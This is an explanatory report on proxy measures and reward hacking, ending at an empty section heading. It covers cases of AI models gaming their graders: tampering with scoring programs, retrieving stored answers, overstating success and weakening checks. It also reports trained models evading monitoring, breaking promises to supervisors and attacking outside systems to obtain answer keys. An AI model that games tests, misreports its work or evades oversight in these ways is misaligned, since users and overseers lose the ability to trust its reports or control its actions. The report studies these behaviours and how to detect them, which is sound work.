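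The first signs were complaints from some users, after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, that the model's tone was oddly familiar. OpenAI then looked for verbal habits in the model's answers, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include the word. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" 52 percent, which did not seem alarming at the time.

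Mentions of creatures rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins but only 2.5 percent of all responses. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions, which called for playful language, could explain some of this. But when OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without creature words, the Nerdy reward tended to score the ones with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets it examined.

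The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of the goblins appeared elsewhere. As mentions rose during training with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could strengthen the habit further:

1. The reward favours playful answers, and some of these contain goblins.
2. The model produces more answers with goblins.
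3. Developers use some of the model's answers as examples for supervised training.
4. The model learns the habit from those examples too, even where no reward asks for it.

OpenAI found many such examples in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This supports its explanation but does not prove it. Retraining the model without the Nerdy reward would be a stronger test, but an expensive one for such a minor problem.

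In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. For Codex, its programming assistant, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction, which Willison (2026) quotes. It told the model never to mention goblins, gremlins, pigeons or any other creature unless they were clearly relevant.

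### Where the gaps came from

These cases mix the four variants of Goodhart's law, but for an organisation it matters more whether the proxy already differed from the goal before any optimisation. In the health-cost case it did, because even a perfect forecast of cost would have ranked Black patients below equally ill White patients. A more accurate model could not have helped, so Optum had to change the target. Cost was the wrong target only for the stated goal, and an insurer that wanted to predict which patients would be expensive could have used the same scores without this problem.

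The Bing metrics were also wrong from the start. Nobody was trying to raise queries by making the results worse, but the bug showed that worse results would raise them. If Bing had trained its ranking to maximise queries per user, the ranking would probably have come to waste people's time in many less obvious ways.

With the pneumonia model, the gap began in the data, and ordinary training was enough to widen it. The training loss rewards any feature that predicts the diagnosis, and the hospital predicted it very well. Testing on the held-out images could not reveal the problem because the hospital predicted the diagnosis in those images too.

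Twitter's ranking picks the posts with the highest predicted engagement from a large supply, much as the support desk picked the best-scoring of many replies. A more intensive search would probably find more posts that attract attention but that users don't want. But Milli and colleagues examined the feed at only one point in time, so their results can't show whether the gap between engagement and what users want had grown.

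OpenAI's two cases are the clearest examples of a gap that grew during optimisation. Users' ratings had been useful information, and a reward for playfulness that slightly favoured goblins would have done little harm if OpenAI had only used it to compare a few finished answers. Training turned these small biases into habits. In the goblin case, the habit then entered the data for later models, so removing the reward was not enough to get rid of it.

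### How often do proxies fail?

These six failures don't show how often proxies fail, because people write about proxies when they fail. Kohavi and colleagues chose five puzzling experiments to explain from the thousands Microsoft had run. A company whose proxy works has little reason to publish an account of it, and few people would read one.

Some of the evidence is less selective. Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to report only the bad news, and they found that users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. Zech and colleagues found that a model did significantly worse at outside hospitals than at its own in three of five comparisons. Even so, researchers tend to look where they already suspect a problem.

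Other failures are never discovered. To find theirs, Obermeyer and colleagues needed medical records that outsiders seldom get. The word "goblin" is easy to count, but a reward that made a model slightly overconfident would leave no single word to search for. The published cases could therefore make proxies look worse or better than they are. To estimate how often proxies fail, someone would have to choose a sample of them without knowing how they had turned out, and check each against a better measure of the goal.

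## Do frontier models pursue the score itself?

In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program that had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People play it to finish the race, but the program's reward was the game's score, and a boat also scores by picking up items on the course. Rogero (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recounts in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that the boat sped in circles collecting these items instead of completing the race.

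The program could not have known it was doing anything wrong. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models (the most capable models of their time), says in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the program had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for or how people meant the game to be played. Frontier models are trained on a great deal of text about races, tests and cheating, and can usually describe what a user wants.

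When such a model games a test, training may have made that behaviour more likely, as it did with the boat, without giving the model any aim. Or the model may have come to treat a high score as its goal. Behaviour learned without an aim tends to appear in situations similar to those in training, while a model that pursued the score would look for new ways to raise it in any situation where it found a score.

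### How often models game their graders

METR tested o3, an OpenAI model, on programming and AI research tasks. In some runs, o3 tampered with the scoring program or found a stored answer instead of doing the work. This happened in 0.7 percent of runs on one large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a second set, possibly because o3 could read the whole scoring program there. The tasks in the second set may also have been harder. On one of them, o3 eventually did this in every run.

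METR then took a task on which o3 did this often and added various instructions, running the model 20 times with each. Rogero reproduces the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to exploit the scoring |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
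| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| This will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

With so few runs, even the difference between 14 and 19 could be chance, so the table doesn't show that asking for the intended methods made the behaviour more common. But no instruction came close to stopping it. Ignorance of the user's intention doesn't explain the behaviour either, since o3 answered "no" all 10 times when METR asked whether one of its plans followed that intention.

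METR also notes that o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests. If it pursued them, it did so because of what it had learned in training, where similar tasks carried a reward.

Other instructions have worked much better. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written description of what the program should do. They told models to follow the description, so a model could pass only by exploiting the tests. On a set of short problems, GPT-5 exploited the tests 92 percent of the time under a loosely worded instruction and 1 percent of the time under a strict one, which told it to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. The same change lowered o3's rate from over 85 percent to 33 percent.

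The strict wording helped less on realistic tasks involving many files, where GPT-5's rate fell only from 66 to 54 percent. Zhong and colleagues then gave the models a phrase they could submit to hand the task to a person. This cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

METR mostly told o3 what not to do. The more successful instructions also gave the model an alternative when it got stuck, which may partly explain why they worked better. The support desk could do the same by letting its assistant pass a ticket to Maria without losing a point.

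Rates also vary enormously between current models. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a security company that tests models for AI developers, launched a public comparison called the Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, gives these rates of reward hacking across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Rate |
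|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

In its own announcement, Gray Swan reports that the lowest rates were between 0.7 and 9.5 percent, all for OpenAI and Anthropic models. It lists slightly different versions of the OpenAI models. The company says it pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes, though AI developers are also its customers. Twenty-five scenarios are a small sample of what a model might meet at work, so the difference between 0.8 and 4.1 percent may mean little, though the difference between 4 and 60 percent is much harder to dismiss.

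The behaviour also occurs outside tests. Rogero cites an analysis of coding sessions with real users by Transluce, a research organisation, which found high rates of models overstating their success and weakening the checks on their work. Nearly 2 percent of the sessions were flagrant or highly consequential cases.

### Do abler models do it more?

Wang and colleagues' Proxy Compression Hypothesis implies that reward hacking should get worse as models become more capable. The evidence from frontier models conflicts.

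Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally exploited the impossible tests more often. GPT-5, which performed best on the original tasks, exploited the tests on 76 percent of one set of realistic tasks. But the newer, more capable Claude models in the study did so less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite overall. They gave models 30 large programming tasks, from a small tool for reading data files to an entire operating-system kernel. The models could see tests that checked each feature separately. A second, hidden set of tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The study's measure of reward hacking is

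gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, and the stronger models had smaller gaps. The gaps also tended to grow with program size. The gap that only one run in ten exceeded rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Both measures depend on ability as well as cheating, but in opposite directions. A model passes an impossible test only if its exploit works, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails counts as honest. In the other study, a weak model that works honestly can count as a cheat. Suppose two models pass every visible test without cheating, but the stronger one passes 90 percent of the hidden tests and the weaker one 60 percent. The gaps between their visible and hidden pass rates are then 10 and 40 points.

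Some of the gaps in *SpecBench* came from obvious exploits, such as a 2,900-line program that memorised the test inputs. Others came from features that worked alone but not together, which could equally result from poor engineering. The smaller gaps of stronger models may therefore mainly show that they write better programs.

Two reports from June 2026 suggest the opposite. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a well-known benchmark. Rogero reports that the reviewer judged 63 percent of the successful attempts to have retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Cursor found that more capable models generally did this more often, except for the GPT models. A programmer at work might sensibly look up a published fix, so retrieving one is weaker evidence of bad intentions than tampering with a test. But it makes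 the score nearly useless as a measure of skill.

The next day METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup, and did not treat the results as a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

No single trend easily fits all these results. Cursor treats the GPT models as an exception, Zhong and colleagues treat the Claude models as one, and by December both families had some of the lowest rates in Gray Swan's comparison. These studies used different tasks and definitions, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a developer's training choices can matter at least as much as a model's ability.

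Rogero finds clearer evidence that more capable models use more sophisticated exploits. He also cites research in which models that behaved well on standard tasks began using exploits on harder versions. A low rate of exploits in one set of scenarios therefore may not hold when a customer gives the model harder tasks.

### Reward as an aim and reward as a shaping force

High rates of reward hacking don't show that models pursue reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that a model can keep taking actions that lead to high reward without having any concept of reward. For example, the policy-gradient step that trained the support assistant to close tickets without solving them would have worked the same way on an assistant that had no information about the seven-day rule.

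Training a model with rewards can also teach it a goal other than the one rewarded. Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran to the right-hand end anyway.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The measure was correct, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. But throughout training, running to the right earned the same reward as getting the coin, so the two goals could not be distinguished by score. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model similarly learned to recognise the hospital, even though its training labels were correct. An organisation can therefore specify its measure correctly and still get a model that pursues something else.

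Suppose the assistant at the support desk has learned to close tickets without solving them. The company then announces, in a memo the assistant can read, that it will stop using the seven-day rule and will instead score each ticket by phoning the customer.

- If training left only a habit, the assistant goes on closing tickets unsolved.
- If it picked up some other aim that used to earn points, such as keeping conversations short, it goes on keeping them short.
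- If it pursues the score, it starts to solve problems, or looks for a way to influence the phone calls.

But an assistant that did what the company wanted might also start solving problems, because it would learn from the memo what the company cares about. So the company couldn't tell from a change in behaviour which of the two kinds of assistant it had.

Turner's argument shows that reward need not become a model's aim, but it sometimes might, and there is a reason to expect this in large language models. A trick for passing one test works only on that test, but working out what the grader checks and then supplying it can score well on nearly all tests. Training on thousands of different tasks could therefore keep strengthening this general strategy. The CoastRunners program, by contrast, had only one game to learn from and no concept of a grader.

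There is also evidence that current models represent their graders internally. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases from Anthropic's reports. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader, although neither the task nor the model's written reasoning had mentioned one. When researchers weakened the internal signal associated with the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the signal had been affecting what the model did.

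### Setting the grader against the user

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI designed a test for the problem in the support desk's memo. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. "Belief" here means only information that the model has learned and acts on.

The researchers changed the models' beliefs about what the grader preferred by training them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. The documents described what various people and systems preferred, but never how AI models behaved, because a model might have copied that behaviour. The researchers did not put the grader's preferences in the instructions because capable models often recognise such a statement as a test and respond to what they think the tester wants.

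In early trials, the documents described only one party's preferences, and the test failed. Models that learned what one party wanted inferred that the others wanted it too. So Højmark and colleagues put two parties in conflict and trained two copies of each model:

1. The first copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer single ones.
2. The second copy learned the reverse.
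3. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers counted how often each used double quotation marks.

If the first copy uses them 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the code follows the grader's preference by a margin of 40 points. A model that ignored both parties would show no difference, and one that followed users would show a difference in the other direction. Quotation marks suit this test because neither kind is better. The researchers also tested two other points of programming style, and compared the grader with OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law as well as with users.

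They first tried the method on three copies of an open model, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, except that the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model had also leaned towards the grader.

They then applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points during its reinforcement learning. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions followed the grader more. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. The versions differed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. This makes it less likely that the later versions were simply better at absorbing documents.

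A further experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
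|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Differences between percentages can mislead near 0 or 100, where there is little room to change, so Højmark and colleagues mainly compare odds. If p is the probability of breaking the promise, the odds are p/(1 − p). The belief that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds by about 2 for the early version and about 68 for the late version.

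The late version had broken its promise at close to the higher rate even before it learned anything from the documents. The documents therefore changed its behaviour mainly in the other column, where they made it far more honest. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because the documents in that column said that the company's leadership wanted the task finished. The model was following the grader instead, keeping its promises when it took the grader to reward them and breaking them when it did not.

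Explicit training to exploit tests had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, supplied two models trained this way. In one, the average margin in favour of the grader on one matter of style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it was only 15, compared with 2. The invented documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so the models seem to have learned something more general than those particular exploits.

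This is the best evidence so far that training can make a model follow its grader, but it has several limits. The o3 versions came from a single training run and had received no safety training, so the finding may not apply to the o3 that customers used. The tasks were mostly short. The "users" in the documents were programmers in general, and a model might reasonably give their preferences about quotation marks less weight than a direct request from the person it is helping. The method also assumes that the extra training changed only the intended beliefs, which Højmark and colleagues did not check broadly.

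The test also does not show why a model follows the grader. The model may value approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval to protect some other aim from further training. Both motives would give the same result as long as a grader was present, but they would lead to different behaviour once the model had nothing more to lose by displeasing the grader.

### What models learn from exploiting their tests

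In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can teach a model much more than how to exploit tests, which gives developers more reason to worry about it. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the experiment and repeat it with other models.

MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about possible exploits, either in its instructions or in invented documents added to its training text. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that came from Anthropic's own training and could be passed by cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, they tested it in situations unrelated to those tasks. According to Rogero's summary, learning to exploit the tasks drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research.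 The documents alone had not produced this change. Later training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

One possible explanation is that the model learns about itself as well as the task. Golechha and colleagues suggest that it may generalise from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". If so, changing the meaning of the exploit should change what the model learns from it.

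MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that exploits were acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to exploit the tasks, but it became much less misaligned in other situations. With permission, exploiting a task counts as following instructions, so the reward no longer strengthens behaviour that appears forbidden.

Permission also lets developers see which tests a model can exploit. But Rogero says the reasons permission works are poorly understood, and later research found that its protection is incomplete. Anthropic's researchers recommend it as one of several defences.

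In March 2026, Golechha and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute published a replication with four open models, of 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, to test whether the effect depended on Anthropic's private models and training. When the instructions described the exploits but told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most training settings. When the models had only read about the exploits in documents, the two Olmo models learned to use them and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

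They used the documents to train each Olmo model twice, from different random starting points. The table gives the share of responses that an AI judge counted as misaligned on two of the tests.

| Model and run | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% |

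On the two other sets of questions, the rates ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent, so the misalignment was serious on some questions but far from general. Two runs of the same model could also differ greatly.

Golechha and colleagues also trained control copies in the same way but with the exploits disabled, to separate the effect of cheating from that of reinforcement learning. The larger Olmo model was significantly more misaligned than its control. The effect of cheating was less clear for the smaller one, because its control had also drifted slightly towards misalignment. Unlike Anthropic, they found that training on the documents increased misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning.

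They did not clearly reproduce the benefit of permission either. They trained the smaller Olmo model under six instructions, ranging from forbidding exploits to asking for them, and found the most misalignment on the two tests above when the instruction permitted exploits. This was a limited trial on one small model, but it gives an organisation reason to check that permission helps its own model before relying on it.

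Models seem to differ in how readily reward hacking spreads from one task to another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. After supervised training on exploits, GPT-OSS models carried the behaviour over to other coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. Golechha and colleagues wonder whether their models just memorised the three exploits they had. A wider variety might have forced the models to learn a general strategy of seeking reward.

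In July 2026, developers gained a more urgent reason to study these effects. Rogero recounts that OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking.

In August, Anthropic reported a much larger experiment. It trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 environments from its own production training that it knew were exploitable. It wanted to see what an ordinary training run might produce if a developer made no serious effort to prevent or detect reward hacking.

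Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack in Anthropic's simulations. Afterwards, it attacked outside organisations' systems in simulated cybersecurity tests to get an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, give dangerous advice about biological weapons when a grader would reward it, and evade monitoring so it could cheat. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score highly.

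The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when it had nothing to gain by misbehaving. Anthropic found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond its current task.

The two Anthropic experiments therefore produced different kinds of bad behaviour. In 2025, cheating seemed to make the model worse in general, and it was willing to sabotage safety research although this earned it nothing. In 2026, the misbehaviour was severe but remained tied to raising the score. The greater variety of exploitable environments in 2026 might explain the difference, since variety would favour a general strategy of pursuing the grader's approval, as Golechha and colleagues' suggestion implies. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in their models and training.

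The later model fits the description of a score-seeker better than any earlier example. It took very different actions for different graders and behaved well when there was no grader to satisfy, which a mere habit of editing tests would not explain. But Anthropic made this model on purpose, and it only tentatively concludes that reward hacking in training is a plausible cause of the recent real incidents. Anthropic also investigated attacks that its models made on real organisations during cybersecurity tests, and could not identify a single root cause.

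A model of this kind is hard to catch with an ordinary safety test. It has no incentive to misbehave if the test offers no score worth cheating for, and if it detects that someone is grading its conduct, it can score by behaving well. Anthropic's standard tests showed little sign of a problem in the model it had trained to cheat. Its audits before release had also failed to reveal misalignment as severe as that seen in the real incidents. Anthropic has since added a test in which the model faces a task it cannot complete without going beyond its permitted targets.

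## How can an organisation check its measure and keep it useful?

An organisation has to check its tests as well as its models. When Anthropic trained a model to cheat, the company's standard tests showed little sign of a problem. Social scientists have long experience of checking measures, because they study things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. They ask whether a measure has construct validity, meaning that it measures what people say it measures.

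### Testing the seven-day rule

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) adapted the social scientists' checks for computer systems. They begin with reliability, which means that a measure should give about the same result again if nothing relevant has changed. They cite a statistical model that scored an experienced New York teacher at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

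A badly chosen period can make a measure unreliable. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up the wages paid into a claimant's account over a one-month period, starting when the person submitted the claim. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so receive too little benefit.

The support desk's seven-day period could cause similar trouble. A customer who uses the software only for month-end invoices may not discover for three weeks that a fix has failed. The desk can recalculate last year's scores with periods of 5, 14 and 30 days. If a different assistant scores highest each time, the choice of assistant depends on the length of the period, which somebody picked for convenience.

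Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects, and the desk can check each one.

| Aspect | Question | A check at the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | See whether Maria, whom her colleagues consider excellent, scores well |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover everything relevant and nothing else? | List what "solved" includes, and stop counting thank-you notes as failures |
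| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other good measures of the same thing? | Phone 200 customers and ask whether the software works |
| Discriminant validity | Does it partly measure something else? | See whether scores change when reopening a ticket takes more clicks |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it leaves out? | See whether customers whose tickets stay closed renew their contracts |
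| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people have good reason to believe? | See whether experienced staff outscore trainees on similar faults |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | See whether staff stop following up because a reply would reopen the ticket |

Suppose the company moves the "reopen" button behind a login, and the score rises from 80 to 88 percent although the assistant has not changed. The rule then partly measures how hard it is for customers to complain.

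Agreement between two measures is reassuring only if one of them is already known to be good. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a system American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It counts new arrests as reoffending, which misses some crimes and includes some innocent people. Its scores would probably agree with any other system that counts arrests, because both would have the same fault. Likewise, a fourteen-day rule would mostly agree with the seven-day rule, since both count customers who gave up as successes. The phone calls are a better check because they can reach those customers.

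Such checks can't prove that a measure is valid, however many an organisation runs. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and say that people have to argue for it with evidence.

### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

A company that buys a ready-made model will probably compare candidates on published benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4 percent of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most articles defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with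 "harmlessness".

The choice of tasks can also mislead. If a benchmark borrows its questions from an exam that forbids calculators, the examiners will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that success on these questions would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested benchmarks directly by running 53 models on 56 of them, whereas the review judged benchmarks by what their articles reported. They set aside eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Benchmarks for the same quality should produce similar rankings and agree more with each other than with benchmarks for different qualities.

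Safety benchmarks often failed the first of these tests. Rankings from different benchmarks for bias, or for refusing harmful requests, were often only weakly correlated. Capability benchmarks instead failed to separate different concepts, since a "reasoning" benchmark often agreed with a "knowledge" benchmark as closely as with another reasoning benchmark. In a comparison of three concepts, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than sharing a concept did.

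One question in BBQ, a widely reported test of bias, describes a woman and a man who often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ's accuracy score were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Yet this score is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

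Desai and colleagues warn against reading too much into the weak agreement among safety benchmarks, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that vary independently. They also did not remove the effect of general ability, which could make all the capability rankings look alike. Even so, the support company should read some of the questions in a benchmark called "helpfulness" before choosing a model because it scores highest there.

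### A second measure, kept out of training

Checks made before training can't show whether a measure will still track the goal once a machine has been trained on it. To find out, an organisation needs a held-out measure, a second measure of the same goal that plays no part in training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to grade robots, recommends scoring the same outputs with both the training grader and a panel of graders that weren't used to train the policy. In the method it describes, the organisation then reports how many of the outputs that passed the training grader were rejected by the panel.

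Suppose the support assistant answers 500 test questions. Early in training, 400 answers pass the training grader and the panel rejects 10 percent of those, leaving 360. Later, 460 pass the grader but the panel rejects 30 percent of those, leaving 322. The training score has risen from 80 to 92 percent, while the number of answers that pass both the grader and the panel has fallen.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of split in real training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with rubrics as the reward. A fairly weak AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, applied the rubrics in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, applied them in others. Three frontier models from different companies formed the held-out panel.

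Under the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The researchers also took the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met and counted how many all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
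| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong | Science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The same pattern appeared on a separate medical benchmark. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

The gap between the measured score and actual performance can be far wider when the model already cheats before training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment with a model that, before reinforcement learning, gamed the tests in 56.2 percent of the responses that passed them. After training on only 320 responses, the share that passed had risen from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the share that was correct had fallen from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. *VeriGate* (2026) reports a milder case, in which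 the score from a reward model climbed quickly but the correctness of the answers hardly changed. The problems in that comparison were very hard, and *VeriGate*'s own method also solved almost none of them.

A held-out measure can reveal only faults that it doesn't share with the training measure. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even with the strong judge, judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A panel using the same rubrics could not have revealed this, because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things.

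The second measure also loses its independence if the engineers use it to choose among many versions of the assistant.

### Predicting a result that takes years

The best check often takes the longest. The support company wants to know whether its assistant makes customers renew their annual contracts, but it can't wait a year to judge each version. Bing's engineers had a similar problem when they replaced queries per user with a measure closer to long-term satisfaction.

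Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term results into a forecast of the long-term one. The support company would start with last year's customers, whose decisions it already knows, and calculate how often each kind of customer renewed. It would then run an experiment in which some customers get the old assistant and others get the new one, and apply last year's renewal rates to both groups. With invented numbers:

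| Two weeks after the ticket | Renewed last year | Share of customers, old assistant | Share of customers, new assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket closed, still using the software | 90% | 60% | 62% |
| Ticket closed, no longer using it | 50% | 10% | 23% |
| Ticket reopened, still using the software | 80% | 25% | 10% |
| Ticket reopened, no longer using it | 40% | 5% | 5% |

The forecast renewal rate is 77.3 percent for the new assistant's customers and 81.0 percent for the old assistant's, because many people who stopped complaining had also stopped using the software. Judged by closed tickets alone, the new assistant looks much better, with 85 percent closed against 70 percent for the old one.

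The method relies on an assumption called surrogacy, which means that once the company knows a customer's short-term results, also knowing which assistant the customer had wouldn't help it predict renewal. The assumption fails if the new assistant promises an upgrade that the company doesn't plan to release, because customers would keep using the software at first and leave when the upgrade didn't appear. The method also assumes that the relationship between short-term results and renewal is the same as last year, which may not be true if a cheaper competitor has arrived.

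Athey and colleagues tested the idea on a job-training programme in California and found that a year and a half of employment records would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years. But nobody was running the programme to raise that forecast. If the company trained its assistant to maximise the index, the assistant might learn to send daily reminders to log in, which would increase use of the software without making anyone keener to renew.

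### Auditing the automatic tests

Automatic tests can contain mistakes because people write them, even though they look more trustworthy than forecasts or AI judges. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, a model must write a fix that passes both the tests the faulty program failed and tests that check that nothing else has broken. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

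Even this careful review missed many faulty problems. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it no longer recommended the benchmark. Its model o3 had not reliably solved 138 of the problems in 64 attempts, so OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each one. According to the blog Useful Machines, the engineers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of these problems. Some tests were so narrow that they rejected correct fixes.

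The audit covered only 138 problems that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4 percent fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it does mean that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, about a sixth, were faulty. OpenAI also found that some of the problems had appeared in models' training data.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then had to audit it too. Frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. If so, a model that passed 80.3 percent of the tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed all the sound ones. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that programs could score highly on eight benchmarks for AI agents without solving the tasks.

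The faults an audit can find depend on which results it examines. Reading the problems that a good model failed, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, mostly uncovers tests that reject correct work. An auditor who wants to find tests that accept bad work has to read the solutions that passed. The support desk should therefore read some reopened tickets, to find the ones reopened by a thank-you note, and some closed tickets, to find the customers who gave up.

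Faulty tests also waste training. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) built an AI judge to look for problems with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. Problems that the team's model never solved were much more likely to be flawed, so an unsolved problem isn't necessarily hard. Removing the flawed problems improved the trained model on two of three benchmarks and made little difference on the third.

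### Stopping early and penalising drift

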